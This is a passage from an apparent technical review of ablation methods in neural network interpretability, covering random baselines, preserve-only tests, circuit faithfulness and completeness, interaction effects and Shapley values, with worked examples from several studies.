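Suppose, for example, that 99 random sets do damage spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and that M does damage of 1. The random average is 0.1 and the standard deviation about 0.06, so z is about 15. If one more random set includes a vital unit and does damage of 10, the average rises to 0.2, the standard deviation rises to almost 1, and z falls to 0.8. By this measure M looks ordinary, although it did more damage than 99 of the 100 random sets. The p-value, which depends only on rank, rises from 0.01 to 0.02.

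Wilam therefore avoided z-scores and reported the damage beyond the random average directly. The tests covered 16 constructs with positions where Python's grammar dictates the next token. The measure was the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token. At the end of training, the median extra loss from removing the carriers was 0.40, enough to divide that probability by about 1.5. For "try", the extra loss was 5.95 on top of an original loss of 0.088, so the probability of the right token fell from roughly 92% to about 0.2%.

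For 14 of the 16 constructs, ablating the carriers did more damage than the average for random sets. If each construct were a coin toss, the probability of 14 or more successes would be 0.002. Comparing with the average makes the test stricter, because a few very damaging random sets raise it above the damage from a typical one.

Wilam also tested each construct separately against 320 random sets. With 16 tests, one may succeed by luck. The standard Holm correction adjusts for this by requiring the strongest result to have a p of at most 0.05/16, or 0.003125. The smallest p possible with 320 sets is 1/321, or 0.003115, just under the limit. With 200 sets, no construct could have passed, however large its effect. At the end of training, removing the carriers of 8 constructs did more damage than removing any of the 320 random sets, and all 8 results remained significant after the correction.

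However, the random sets matched the carriers only in number. The carriers of the "for" loop tend to be units that also carry many other constructs, so some of the damage may come from losing units that are useful for Python in general. Ablating the carriers of an unrelated construct would be a closer comparison.

### Off-target tasks

Another way to tell whether M has a specific role or is generally useful is to remove it and test the network on tasks that M should not affect. When Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responded to beds, the classifier's accuracy over all 365 scene types fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. These results helped explain why Morcos and colleagues had found that highly selective units matter little to overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that finding, but also found that the more selective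 a unit was, the more accuracy tended to fall on the scene type most affected by its removal.

The largest drop in accuracy across 365 scene classes will look fairly bad for any unit, because there are so many classes to choose from. A match between the affected scenes and what the unit responds to is more convincing. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls mainly hurt recognition of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs, and accuracy on waterfalls fell by 50 points.

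Off-target tasks are only informative if they are about as easy to disrupt as the target task. Removing the 126 random neurons from Qwen3-8B hurt competition mathematics and spared general knowledge, so a careless comparison of the two would have suggested that those neurons were specific to mathematics. The same thing happened in other models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, random removal lowered the Math500 score from 94.6% to 58.0%, while general knowledge fell by less than two points. Competition mathematics may suffer first because its problems need long solutions, in which one mistake can spoil the answer. A researcher can allow for this by also calculating the gap between target and off-target damage for the random sets, and checking whether the gap for M is unusually large.

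### When an ablation does nothing

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a case in which the selected components seemed to matter less than random ones. Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in millions of single cells, and biologists have hoped to learn from its attention patterns which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov ranked its 324 attention heads by how well their patterns matched a database of known regulatory links, then zeroed the top-ranked heads. The test measured how well scores taken from the model's attention predicted which genes change activity when experimenters suppress another gene, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

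| Removed | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.704 |
| Top 5 heads | 0.704 |
| Top 20 heads | 0.703 |
| Top 50 heads | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| MLP blocks of layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |
| MLP block of layer 8 | 0.699 |

Removing top-ranked heads produced no statistically significant changes. Removing 20 random heads did significant harm, and so did removing the MLP block of layer 8, which Kendiukhov included as an unrelated layer. All the effects are small, and the intact score is modest given that ranking genes by how much their activity varies, without any model, scored 0.881.

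A null result may mean that the intervention failed, so Kendiukhov checked that each intervention had changed the network's internal activity. Removing top-ranked heads changed the model's outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads make no causal contribution to the predictions, and that the relevant computation is spread redundantly through the network.

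Part of this may simply reflect which layer the score came from. The intact score of 0.704 matches the one Kendiukhov obtained from the attention patterns of layer 13. If the ablated runs were also scored from that layer, removing the MLP blocks of layers 13 to 15 could not have changed the result, because the network computes layer 13's attention before it reaches any of them. The same applies to removing all 18 heads in layer 14, which also did not change the score at all. Layer 8 comes earlier, so damage there can affect the score. The best matches to the database were concentrated in late layers, whereas a random draw would normally include heads from early ones. Random heads from the same layers as the selected ones would have been a fairer comparison.

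The p-value for the 20 random heads, below 10⁻⁸, is based on variation across the 280 suppressed genes, so it shows that this draw did harm consistently across genes, not that random draws usually do harm. In a related experiment with three random draws, one had a significant effect (p < 10⁻⁶) and the other two did not.

A positive control is an intervention that should produce an effect, so it helps show whether a test could have detected one. Ranka and Chopra copied a network's internal activity for an illusion picture into its processing of a version without the illusion, and the output image didn't change. They concluded that the network represents the illusion without expressing it. But in the version of this test with a single denoising step, an artificial brightness signal inserted inside the network didn't reach the output either. A null result from that version is therefore uninformative,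 and their conclusion has to rest on the other tests.

### What a random baseline cannot show

A small p-value shows that M is unusual among sets of its kind, but not what M does or even that every member contributes. In the illusion study, 84 of the 140 selected channels responded more strongly to the second patch, and zeroing these alone reduced the signal by 36.2%. Zeroing the channels that responded more strongly to the first patch had no significant effect. The full set therefore passed the test even though dozens of its members contributed little or nothing by themselves.

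The answer also depends on what the researcher measures. Ranka and Chopra zeroed 140 illusion-sensitive channels in the layer where they had measured the signal, and compared the final image with the one from the intact network. At low noise levels, the image changed 9–14% less than it did after they zeroed random channels. They used only five random sets for each noise level, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison with 500. Still, illusion-sensitive channels may matter less than average to the image the network produces.

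Ablating a set of components can do more damage than ablating any of the random sets because the set performs the computation in question, because it supplies something the computation needs, or because its loss disrupts later processing. Ablating everything outside the set can help separate these possibilities, as can comparing the set with wrong ones that do as much damage when ablated. Researchers have tried this comparison with the IOI circuit.

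## Preserve-only tests

A preserve-only test keeps a named set of components, M, and ablates everything else. Let F(S) be the network's performance when only the components in S produce their normal outputs. Ordinary removal measures F(everything except M), and a preserve-only test measures F(M). Both tests remove components, but from opposite parts of the network, so M is sufficient for a behaviour exactly when the rest of the network is unnecessary for it.

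Suppose that a behaviour either works or fails, and that it depends on components A, B, C and D in one of three ways:

| What the behaviour needs | M | Remove M | Keep only M | M is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | works | works | sufficient, not necessary |
| A and B | A | fails | fails | necessary, not sufficient |
| A or B | A and B | fails | works | both |
| A and B | A and B | fails | works | both |
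| (A and B) or (C and D) | A | works | fails | neither |

If M is sufficient but not necessary, another route to the behaviour must exist outside it. If M is necessary but not sufficient, the network also needs something outside M. If M is both, it contains at least one complete route, and no complete route exists outside it. The two tests don't show how M's members work together, since the pair A and B gives the same results in the OR and AND arrangements. They also don't show that every member contributes, because adding an irrelevant component to the pair would change neither result.

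The last row is the easiest to misread because component A looks irrelevant. Removing A does not impair the behavior, and keeping only A does not preserve it, but A is part of one of two routes that can each produce the behavior.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues turned these ideas into three criteria for their IOI circuit of 26 attention heads. Here F is the average margin, "all" is the whole network, and M is the circuit:

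- **Faithfulness:** |F(all) − F(M)| is small.
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of M, |F(M without K) − F(all without K)| is small.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in M, there is a subset K of the other members for which |F(M without K) − F(M without K and v)| is large.

The IOI circuit's margin was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. The test ablated only attention heads and left all the MLP blocks intact, so it showed only that the 26 heads are enough when combined with the MLP blocks, which the task also needs.

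The OR arrangement shows why a faithful circuit may be incomplete. If M contains only A, it performs as well as the whole network, so it is faithful. But if K is also A, removing K from both leaves M empty, so M fails, while the whole network still works because it has B. The large gap in performance shows that M is missing something the network can use. If M contains both A and B, it passes this test. A also passes the minimality test, because removing it after B destroys the behaviour, even though removing A alone makes no difference.

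Wang and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They built a smaller circuit without the backup heads, which take over when the main heads are removed, and without the heads that lower the right answer's score. Its margin was within 0.1 of the model's, so on faithfulness alone it beat the full circuit. But when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the small circuit and the model, the model's margin stayed much higher than the small circuit's.

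The full circuit passed those checks but failed a harder one, in which a search built up K one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap found was 3.09, or 87% of the intact margin. Wang and colleagues could not test every subset, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. All the circuit's heads passed the minimality test, although some changed the margin by little more than 1% of its intact value.

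Many later papers use "completeness" for a simpler check, in which researchers remove the circuit once and see whether performance collapses. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smallest circuit that passes this check can differ from the smallest faithful circuit. The smallest faithful circuit needs every input to an AND gate but only one input to each OR gate, and the reverse is true of the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour. If components simply add their contributions, both circuits need all of them.

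Most automatic searches start from the intact network and discard connections that seem to make no difference. At an OR, such a search can safely discard one input but then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit is faithful but is missing one of the two inputs, and which one is missing may depend on the order of the search.

"Minimal" can also mean that no smaller subset of the circuit is enough to preserve the behaviour. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) retrained language models so that a behaviour ran through fewer connections, then tested every subset of 19 circuits that had at most 13 connections each. Eleven had no smaller subset that kept accuracy within five points of the full model's. In the worst case, a circuit had 12 connections when 3 were enough. A circuit with both inputs to an OR is minimal by Wang and colleagues' standard but not by this one, because one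 input suffices. In the retrained GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of the original 26, and left out three of the eight backup heads.

### Why the test is harsh

A preserve-only test usually replaces most of the network at once. For example, the IOI circuit contains 1.1% of the model's heads when each head is counted separately at each token position, so the test replaced nearly 99% of them. The kept components may fail only because their inputs are unusual. A failed preserve-only test is therefore weak evidence that M lacks something the behaviour needs.

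A high score also needs a baseline, and the natural choice is a random kept set of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 equally large random sets of connections, and every circuit ranked above all of its random sets. Senthil Kumar also kept random sets of connections, and trained the model further to work through them. For the smallest circuits, with up to 16 connections, median accuracy was 0.1% with the random sets and 96.5% with the selected circuits. For circuits with more than 200 connections, the random sets reached 47.9%, so a moderately good score from a large kept set may be very weak evidence that the right connections were selected.

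In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) ran both removal and preserve-only tests on a small Llama model that labels texts as positive, negative or neutral. They used Indonesian texts to select about 63 of its 512 attention heads, then tested those heads with mean ablation on Indonesian and four related languages. For comparison, they also tested the same number of random heads from outside the selected set. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the intact model's. The "guessing" column is estimated by dividing one third by the model's accuracy on a separate set of texts.

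| Language | Guessing | Keep circuit | Keep random heads | Remove circuit | Remove random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 45 | 81 | 43 | 47 | 86 |
| Javanese | 60 | 83 | 57 | 57 | 79 |
| Minangkabau | 64 | 91 | 62 | 65 | 84 |
| Acehnese | 64 | 88 | 61 | 62 | 82 |
| Buginese | 85 | 103 | 88 | 83 | 98 |

The random heads probably preserved almost nothing, since their accuracy was close to the guessing level in every language. Their highest figure was in Buginese, where they kept 88% of the intact model's accuracy, but the intact model labelled only 39% of the Buginese texts correctly, and guessing would get about 33%. Nur'aini and colleagues explain the preserved accuracy differently, suggesting that the behaviour may be spread over redundant components or that later components compensate. Removing the circuit also brought accuracy down to about the guessing level, so the 53%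 drop in Indonesian was close to a complete loss.

A common way to correct for this is to subtract the score of a network in which every component is ablated, written F(nothing):

normalised faithfulness = (F(M) − F(nothing)) / (F(all) − F(nothing))

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula with mean ablation, and tests completeness by ablating the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. If the score from guessing is used as F(nothing), the Indonesian circuit scores about 0.65 for faithfulness and 0.03 for completeness. Ablating the circuit therefore removes almost all of the model's advantage over guessing, but keeping only the circuit preserves just about two thirds of it.

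The Buginese score of 103% is possible because the discarded heads can lower accuracy as well as raise it. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that ablating them may remove noise. But the intact accuracy is so close to guessing that a difference of three points could easily be chance.

### Scores that depend on the method

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested the IOI circuit with different methods. They varied whether they replaced a head's whole output or only what it sent along particular connections, whether they inserted means or resampled values, and whether they treated token positions separately. The score, which Wang and colleagues had measured at 87%, ranged from below 0%, meaning the circuit favored the wrong name, to above 100%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which kept only the proposed connections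 at the proposed positions, had a median well above 100%.

Even the averaging method changed the scores. Suppose the intact model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total margin by the model's gives 4/4.1, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second, and also found that scores varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

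Some of these differences arise because the replacement values define what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so its mechanism was known. At each position, it calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary under resampling, which puts the same information back, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it. Which result is right depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task. Similarly, mean ablation on IOI can leave in place the signal that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name.

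*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports the same problem. In early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less satisfactory and much less complete. This is probably because patched values from a similar input preserve more of the ordinary processing, so the circuit itself has to compute less. The researchers used mean ablation instead, although they acknowledge that it can push a model into unfamiliar states. Their circuits still fell short under causal scrubbing, a stricter test of whether a proposed explanation predicts which activations can be swapped without changing the output.

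Removal tests seem to depend less on the replacement value than preserve-only tests do, as in Oskin's experiments. When Nur'aini and colleagues repeated their tests with zeros as the replacement value, the preserve-only scores became more variable, and some sets scored well even though removing them did little damage. Removing the selected circuits still did the most damage on average, so they trusted the removal results more for that comparison.

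### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

A circuit can pass these tests and still explain little about how the network performs a particular task. Li and Subramani examined two further properties, consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same components matter across examples of a task, and specific if it differs usefully from the circuits for other tasks.

They studied five language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated every component's importance from gradients and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained every component that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They then zeroed the task's circuit and measured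 accuracy on 200 new examples. They did this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components and once with individual MLP neurons.

To measure necessity, they compared each circuit with a random set from outside it, matched in size and in the mix of component types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

For heads and blocks, necessity averaged 0.56, or 0.59 with mean ablation. The circuits were also consistent, with the task's circuit covering a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit. For neurons, the median was only 3.9%, although removing the few shared neurons did even more damage relative to random sets.

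Specificity showed the opposite pattern. Li and Subramani took the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit and subtracted the average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits. The difference was 29.4 percentage points for neurons but 0.7 points for heads and blocks, where removing another task's circuit did, on average, about as much damage as removing the task's own.

The main reason is that the circuits largely consisted of the same MLP blocks. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. On average, two tasks' circuits shared 56% of the components that appeared in either. For the same task, a second method of estimating importance produced circuits that shared only 23% with the first method's, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The second method's circuits were slightly more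 specific, by 5.4 points.

Not every task followed the pattern. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI didn't affect IOI accuracy, but addition had some heads and blocks of its own. Removing the components that were in addition's circuit but not in another task's lowered accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. These comparisons used a stricter threshold that required a component to appear in every example's circuit.

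A preserve-only test on a single task would not reveal that a circuit isn't specific to that task, because general-purpose blocks help a kept circuit on any task. Li and Subramani suggest that the models may work by sharing components across tasks, in which case the shared components are worth studying in their own right.

### Every subset of the rest

A preserve-only test removes everything outside M at once, which is only one of many possible removals. Suppose two components outside M add +5 and −5 to the same score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both appear unimportant in the test, even though removing either one alone would shift the score by 5.

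Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, set a stricter requirement. Their components are pieces of the network's weights. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. On a given input, each piece has an importance g between 0 and 1, predicted by a small network trained for the purpose. They then multiply each piece by

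m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1, chosen separately for each piece. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. Setting every r to 0 gives the ordinary preserve-only test, and setting every r to 1 restores the intact network. The output should stay roughly the same for these settings and for everything between them. It must therefore survive partial ablations, which remove only some of the unimportant pieces, and graded ablations, which weaken pieces without removing them. The possible settings are infinite, so the method tries random ones during training.

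*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a contrived decomposition that a single all-or-nothing test would miss. For each input in the training data, someone could invent a separate piece of weights that makes the network give the right output, and assign that piece an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on all others. One leftover piece, with an importance of 0 on every input, would make the pieces add up to the network's real weights.

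This decomposition would pass the preserve-only test perfectly on every training input, since each invented piece reproduces the output when all the others are removed. But it is only a lookup table, made without examining how the network works, and it would be useless on new inputs. It fails the stricter requirement because when some of the other invented pieces stay in place, they interfere with the piece for the current input and change the output.

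The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second input, the two sets together should still give the right output on both inputs. An ordinary preserve-only test doesn't guarantee this, because it is never run with extra pieces present.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied the idea to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, an average of 205 of which mattered at any one token. The original model's loss on ordinary text was 2.71. With every r at 0 it was 2.99, and with random values of r it was 2.84. Random values raise the loss less on average than removing everything unimportant, presumably because they leave about half of each unimportant piece in place. They are unlikely to produce the most damaging combinations.

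For that reason, the 2026 method also searches for the values of r that do the most damage. The output's KL divergence from the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 40.2 after 320 steps, so removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces changed the output drastically.

Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust, but they don't think it should withstand every possible attack. A search over thousands of pieces can combine their tiny side effects into a large one, even if none of the pieces plays a real part in the computation. Demanding complete robustness could therefore rule out explanations that are accurate for almost every purpose. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that an explanation should hold up under the ablations researchers are likely to perform, on the inputs those researchers care about.

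## How the effects of several removals combine

Removing two components together can do more damage than the two separate removals added up, or less. It can even do less damage than removing just one of them. To describe these cases, treat d as a function that gives a number for every set of components, with d = 0 for the empty set, and write d(a,b) for the effect of removing a and b together. The interaction between a and b is

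I(a,b) = d(a,b) − d(a) − d(b)

The table shows four patterns with invented numbers, where d is the loss of margin:

| Pattern | d(a) | d(b) | d(a,b) | I(a,b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Overlapping | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Sign-reversing | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

In the redundant pair, either component is enough on its own (the OR arrangement), so performance drops only when both are removed. In the overlapping pair, both components are needed (the AND arrangement), so the first removal causes all the damage and the second adds none. In the sign-reversing pair, removing b undoes the damage from removing a.

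The overlapping and sign-reversing pairs have the same interaction, so I(a,b) alone doesn't show whether a lost function comes back. That depends on the effect of removing b once a is already gone:

d(a,b) − d(a) = d(b) + I(a,b)

If the result is negative, removing b helps. Either b was already harmful, so d(b) is negative, or the interaction is negative enough to outweigh b's usual benefit.

Papers use different names for these effects, and "redundancy" often means what the table calls overlap. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) zeroed all 15 pairs of six attention heads in a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. For one pair, the separate losses of margin added up to 2.244, but the joint loss was only 0.732. The paper calls this pair redundant, but the effect goes beyond overlap. At least one head must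 have caused a loss of 1.122 or more by itself, so removing both heads did less damage than removing that head alone. Removing the other head must have restored part of the margin.

Some papers divide the interaction by the sum of the separate effects, which makes it look large whenever that sum is close to zero. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, reports this ratio but bases its conclusions on the difference between the joint effect and the sum. In one model, the separate effects of removing some attention heads and some MLP neurons added up to about 7.6, but removing them together had an effect of about 5.8. The interactions in the other models were much smaller, and the paper does not interpret them because nobody has repeated the measurements.

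If a gate needs several features at once, removing all of them does no more damage than removing one, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed eight sets of three features from a model trained on gene activity and measured 5,000 effects on other features. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of cases and larger in only 0.14%. The paper concludes that the model has no gates that need several of these features at once, but the results are consistent with such gates and count against OR gates instead.

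### Interactions among three or more

Suppose that any one of three components is enough to keep a margin of 3. Removing one does nothing, removing any two does nothing, and removing all three loses the whole margin. Every pair has an interaction of zero, so a researcher who tested all the pairs would still miss the effect. The interaction among all three is

I(a,b,c) = d(a,b,c) − d(a,b) − d(a,c) − d(b,c) + d(a) + d(b) + d(c)

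which is 3 here. For a set T of any size, the general rule is called the Möbius transform:

I(T) = sum over all subsets K of T of (−1)^(|T|−|K|) · d(K)

where |T| is the number of components in T. In words, start with the joint effect of T, subtract the effects of all its subsets that are one component smaller, add back those that are two smaller, and keep alternating. For a single component, I is just d. The rule also works in reverse, because the effect of removing any set M is the sum of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets:

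d(M) = sum over all non-empty subsets T of M of I(T)

*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this to show that, once a set S has been removed, the effect of also removing a component u is d(u) plus every interaction that links u to one or more members of S. A researcher can therefore measure the total of those interactions without working out each term, by removing S with and without u and subtracting d(u) from the difference.

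### Two networks with the same reversal

Two invented networks show why a restored function doesn't by itself reveal how the components interact. Both start with a margin of +1.

In the P/Q network, a base path gives a margin of +1, part P adds 4, and part Q subtracts 4. The three contributions never affect each other. Removing P leaves −3, so the network gives the wrong answer. Removing both P and Q leaves +1, and the answer is right again.

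In the H/G network, the base path also gives a margin of +1. Part G would lower the margin by 4, but part H suppresses G, so G has no effect while H is present. Removing H alone lets G take effect and lowers the margin to −3, while removing both parts leaves it at +1.

| Condition | P/Q network | H/G network |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | +1 | +1 |
| Remove P, or H | −3 | −3 |
| Remove both parts | +1 | +1 |
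| Remove only Q, or only G | +5 | +1 |

The networks match in the first three conditions, which show that Q or G interferes once its partner is gone, but not whether it also interferes in the intact network. The fourth condition, removing only the suspected interferer, tests this. Removing Q raises the margin to +5 because Q lowers it in the intact network, while removing G changes nothing.

For the P/Q network, d(P) = 4, d(Q) = −4 and d(P,Q) = 0, so the interaction is 0 − 4 + 4 = 0. The effects add exactly, and their opposite signs are enough to produce the reversal. For the H/G network, d(H) = 4, d(G) = 0 and d(H,G) = 0, so the interaction is −4 because one part changes what the other does, which doesn't happen in the P/Q network.

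### Why answers flip suddenly

The four conditions distinguish the two networks only if the researcher records the margin. If they score each answer as right or wrong instead, both networks give the same results: right, wrong, right, right. With a wrong answer counted as a loss of 1, the interaction is −1 in both, although the parts of the P/Q network don't interact.

The answer changes only when the margin crosses zero, even if the margin changes smoothly. A graded ablation of P lowers the margin linearly, from +1 with P at full strength to −3 with P gone. The answer stays right until P has lost a quarter of its strength, and is wrong beyond that point.

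The same threshold can make independent components look like backups for each other. In Khemais's simplified network, three identical components each added to the score independently. Removing any one left the answer unchanged, but removing all three flipped it.

Accuracy is the share of inputs with a positive margin. If the margins are bunched together, a small further drop in margin can flip many answers at once, whereas accuracy falls gradually if they are widely spread.

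Accuracy also usually stops falling near the level of guessing. If a model scores 80%, guessing scores 25% and two removals each lower accuracy by 40 points, removing both can't lower it by much more than 55 points, so the removals will seem to overlap even if their effects on the margin add up. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends continuous measures such as the margin for finding which components contribute, and accepts accuracy for confirming a result, since people often care about whether the model gets the question right.

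### Shapley values

With many components, a full list of interactions is too long to read, so researchers often reduce it to one number per component. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the winnings of a group fairly among its members. For ablation, it works like this:

1. Put the components in some order and remove them one after another.
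2. Record how much the performance falls when component a goes.
3. Repeat this for every possible order and average the results for a.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list the properties that make this average attractive. The values add up to the effect of removing everything. Two components that always contribute equally get equal values, and a component that never contributes gets zero. If performance is the sum of two scores, a component's value is the sum of its values for the two scores. This average is the only way of dividing the total that has all these properties.

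In the H/G network, H and G can be removed in only two orders. Removing H first lowers the margin by 4, and then removing G raises it by 4, so H scores +4 and G scores −4. If G is removed first, neither removal changes the margin, so both score 0. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is (4 + 0)/2 = +2 for H and (−4 + 0)/2 = −2 for G. These values add up to zero, the effect of removing both.

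We can get the same result with less calculation by using interactions. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) explains that the Shapley value weights each interaction in inverse proportion to the number of components in it, so they share it equally. H gets its own effect of 4 plus half the interaction of −4, for a total of 2, and G gets its own effect of 0 plus the other half, for a total of −2.

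H contributes 4 when G is present and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value of 2 matches neither case. Deleting G from the intact network wouldn't help, although its value of −2 suggests it would. A network with no interaction, in which one part adds 2 to the margin and another subtracts 2, would have the same Shapley values. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values can't show whether units depend on each other or overlap.

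*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the smallest and largest contribution that a component makes in any context. The range is 0 to 4 for H and −4 to 0 for G. The paper also shows that a single score for each pair can mislead. Its example is a function that indicates whether an odd number of its three inputs are on, so knowing only one or two inputs doesn't help predict the output. Some standard pair scores are zero for every pair, and others are plus or minus ¼, even though the effect comes entirely from the three inputs together. Each input's range does reveal the dependence, because the input contributes nothing in some contexts and a great deal in others.

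### A game-playing network, lesioned thoroughly

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single removals with Shapley values in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that played Space Invaders. A separate network compressed each screen image into six numbers. The game-playing network received the numbers for two images and chose one of six actions. An evolutionary algorithm had developed both its wiring and its connection strengths. It scored 337 on average, better than random play (148) but far below people (1,652).

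Fakhar and Hilgetag removed a connection by stopping it from passing on any signal, and a neuron by disabling all its connections. They removed each neuron and connection one at a time and tested each damaged network in 512 trials of 16 games. The 51 connections alone have more than 2 quadrillion possible combinations, so for joint removals they sampled 1,000 random orders of removal, which gave about 70,000 combinations.

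Removing either of two input neurons did more damage than removing any other single neuron. The most damaging single connection to remove was a loop from neuron 0 to itself, and removing it ruined the network's play. Yet removing neuron 0 altogether, which takes out the loop and ten other connections, did no harm. If we treat neuron 0's 11 connections as the component being ablated, partial ablation did more damage than full ablation.

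Neuron 0 ranked first among the neurons by Shapley value, and the loop ranked first among the connections. The connection from the input labelled −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although removing it alone had made no particular difference.

The network's activity explains this result. Neuron 0 represents doing nothing. Input −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it in proportion to the neuron's own activity, so other actions are normally chosen. Removing only the loop makes neuron 0 overactive, and the player mostly stops acting. If the connection from input −4 is also removed, neuron 0 never becomes active enough for its action to be chosen, and the player recovers.

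This is a real example of the H/G network, with the loop as H and the connection from input −4 as G. All four conditions were tested. In the fourth, removing only the connection from input −4 didn't improve the score, which rules out the P/Q explanation.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also estimated the interaction between every pair of connections, and this pair had the strongest one. They call it "net-synergy" and give it a positive sign because they measure what connections contribute when present, but it is negative when measured as damage from removal. They found several other pairs in which a second removal seemed to restore performance, a pattern called the Sprague effect after a similar finding in brains. Their count depends on a cutoff that they describe as arbitrary, so it is weak evidence of how common such pairs are.

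Something other than the loop must have put neuron 0 first in the Shapley ranking, although they attribute its own Shapley value to the loop. Removing a whole neuron always removes its inputs together with its loop, so those tests never left neuron 0 excited but uninhibited.

The more damage a single removal did, the more it tended to change the correlations between neurons' activities. Shapley values had no such relationship with activity. A researcher who compared the single-removal ranking with the network's internal activity would therefore have found that they agreed. This would have made the single removals look more trustworthy than they were, and the researcher would still have missed the connection from input −4.

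### Too many subsets

A network with n removable components has 2ⁿ possible sets to remove. Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in GPT-2 small and found that one head could help or hurt depending on which others were present. The model's full set of 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Testing all 10,296 pairs is feasible, but there are 487,344 sets of three. *Learning to Understand* (2024) notes that calculating every interaction exactly takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. *SHAPE* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

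The simplest shortcut is to sample random orders, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did. Dixit and colleagues applied it to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 experts. These experts are alternative MLP blocks, and the model picks two in each layer for each token. They sampled 1,000 orders, which took just under nine days on one GPU. Removing the expert that contributed least to arithmetic slightly raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the five lowest-ranked experts lowered the score by about 4%, and removing the lowest 70 lowered it by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked expert.

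Another approach is to test random subsets and fit a formula that predicts the effects of the others. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active features at one layer. They fitted a formula to 256 subsets and used it to rank 128 others by their effect.

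Across 18 combinations of model and task, the ranking from a purely additive formula with one number per feature had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking. Adding a term for each pair of features raised the average to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 combinations.

These conditions favoured additive formulas, because the features all came from the same token position and mostly from late layers, after which little computation remains that could respond to the removals. In eight of nine comparisons, additive formulas fitted worse at an early layer than at a late one. Additive formulas did much worse when Ma and colleagues added 16 steering directions, which push a model towards a behaviour, instead of removing features. The additive formula then left 64% of the variation in the model's response unexplained, and the formula with pairs left 39%.

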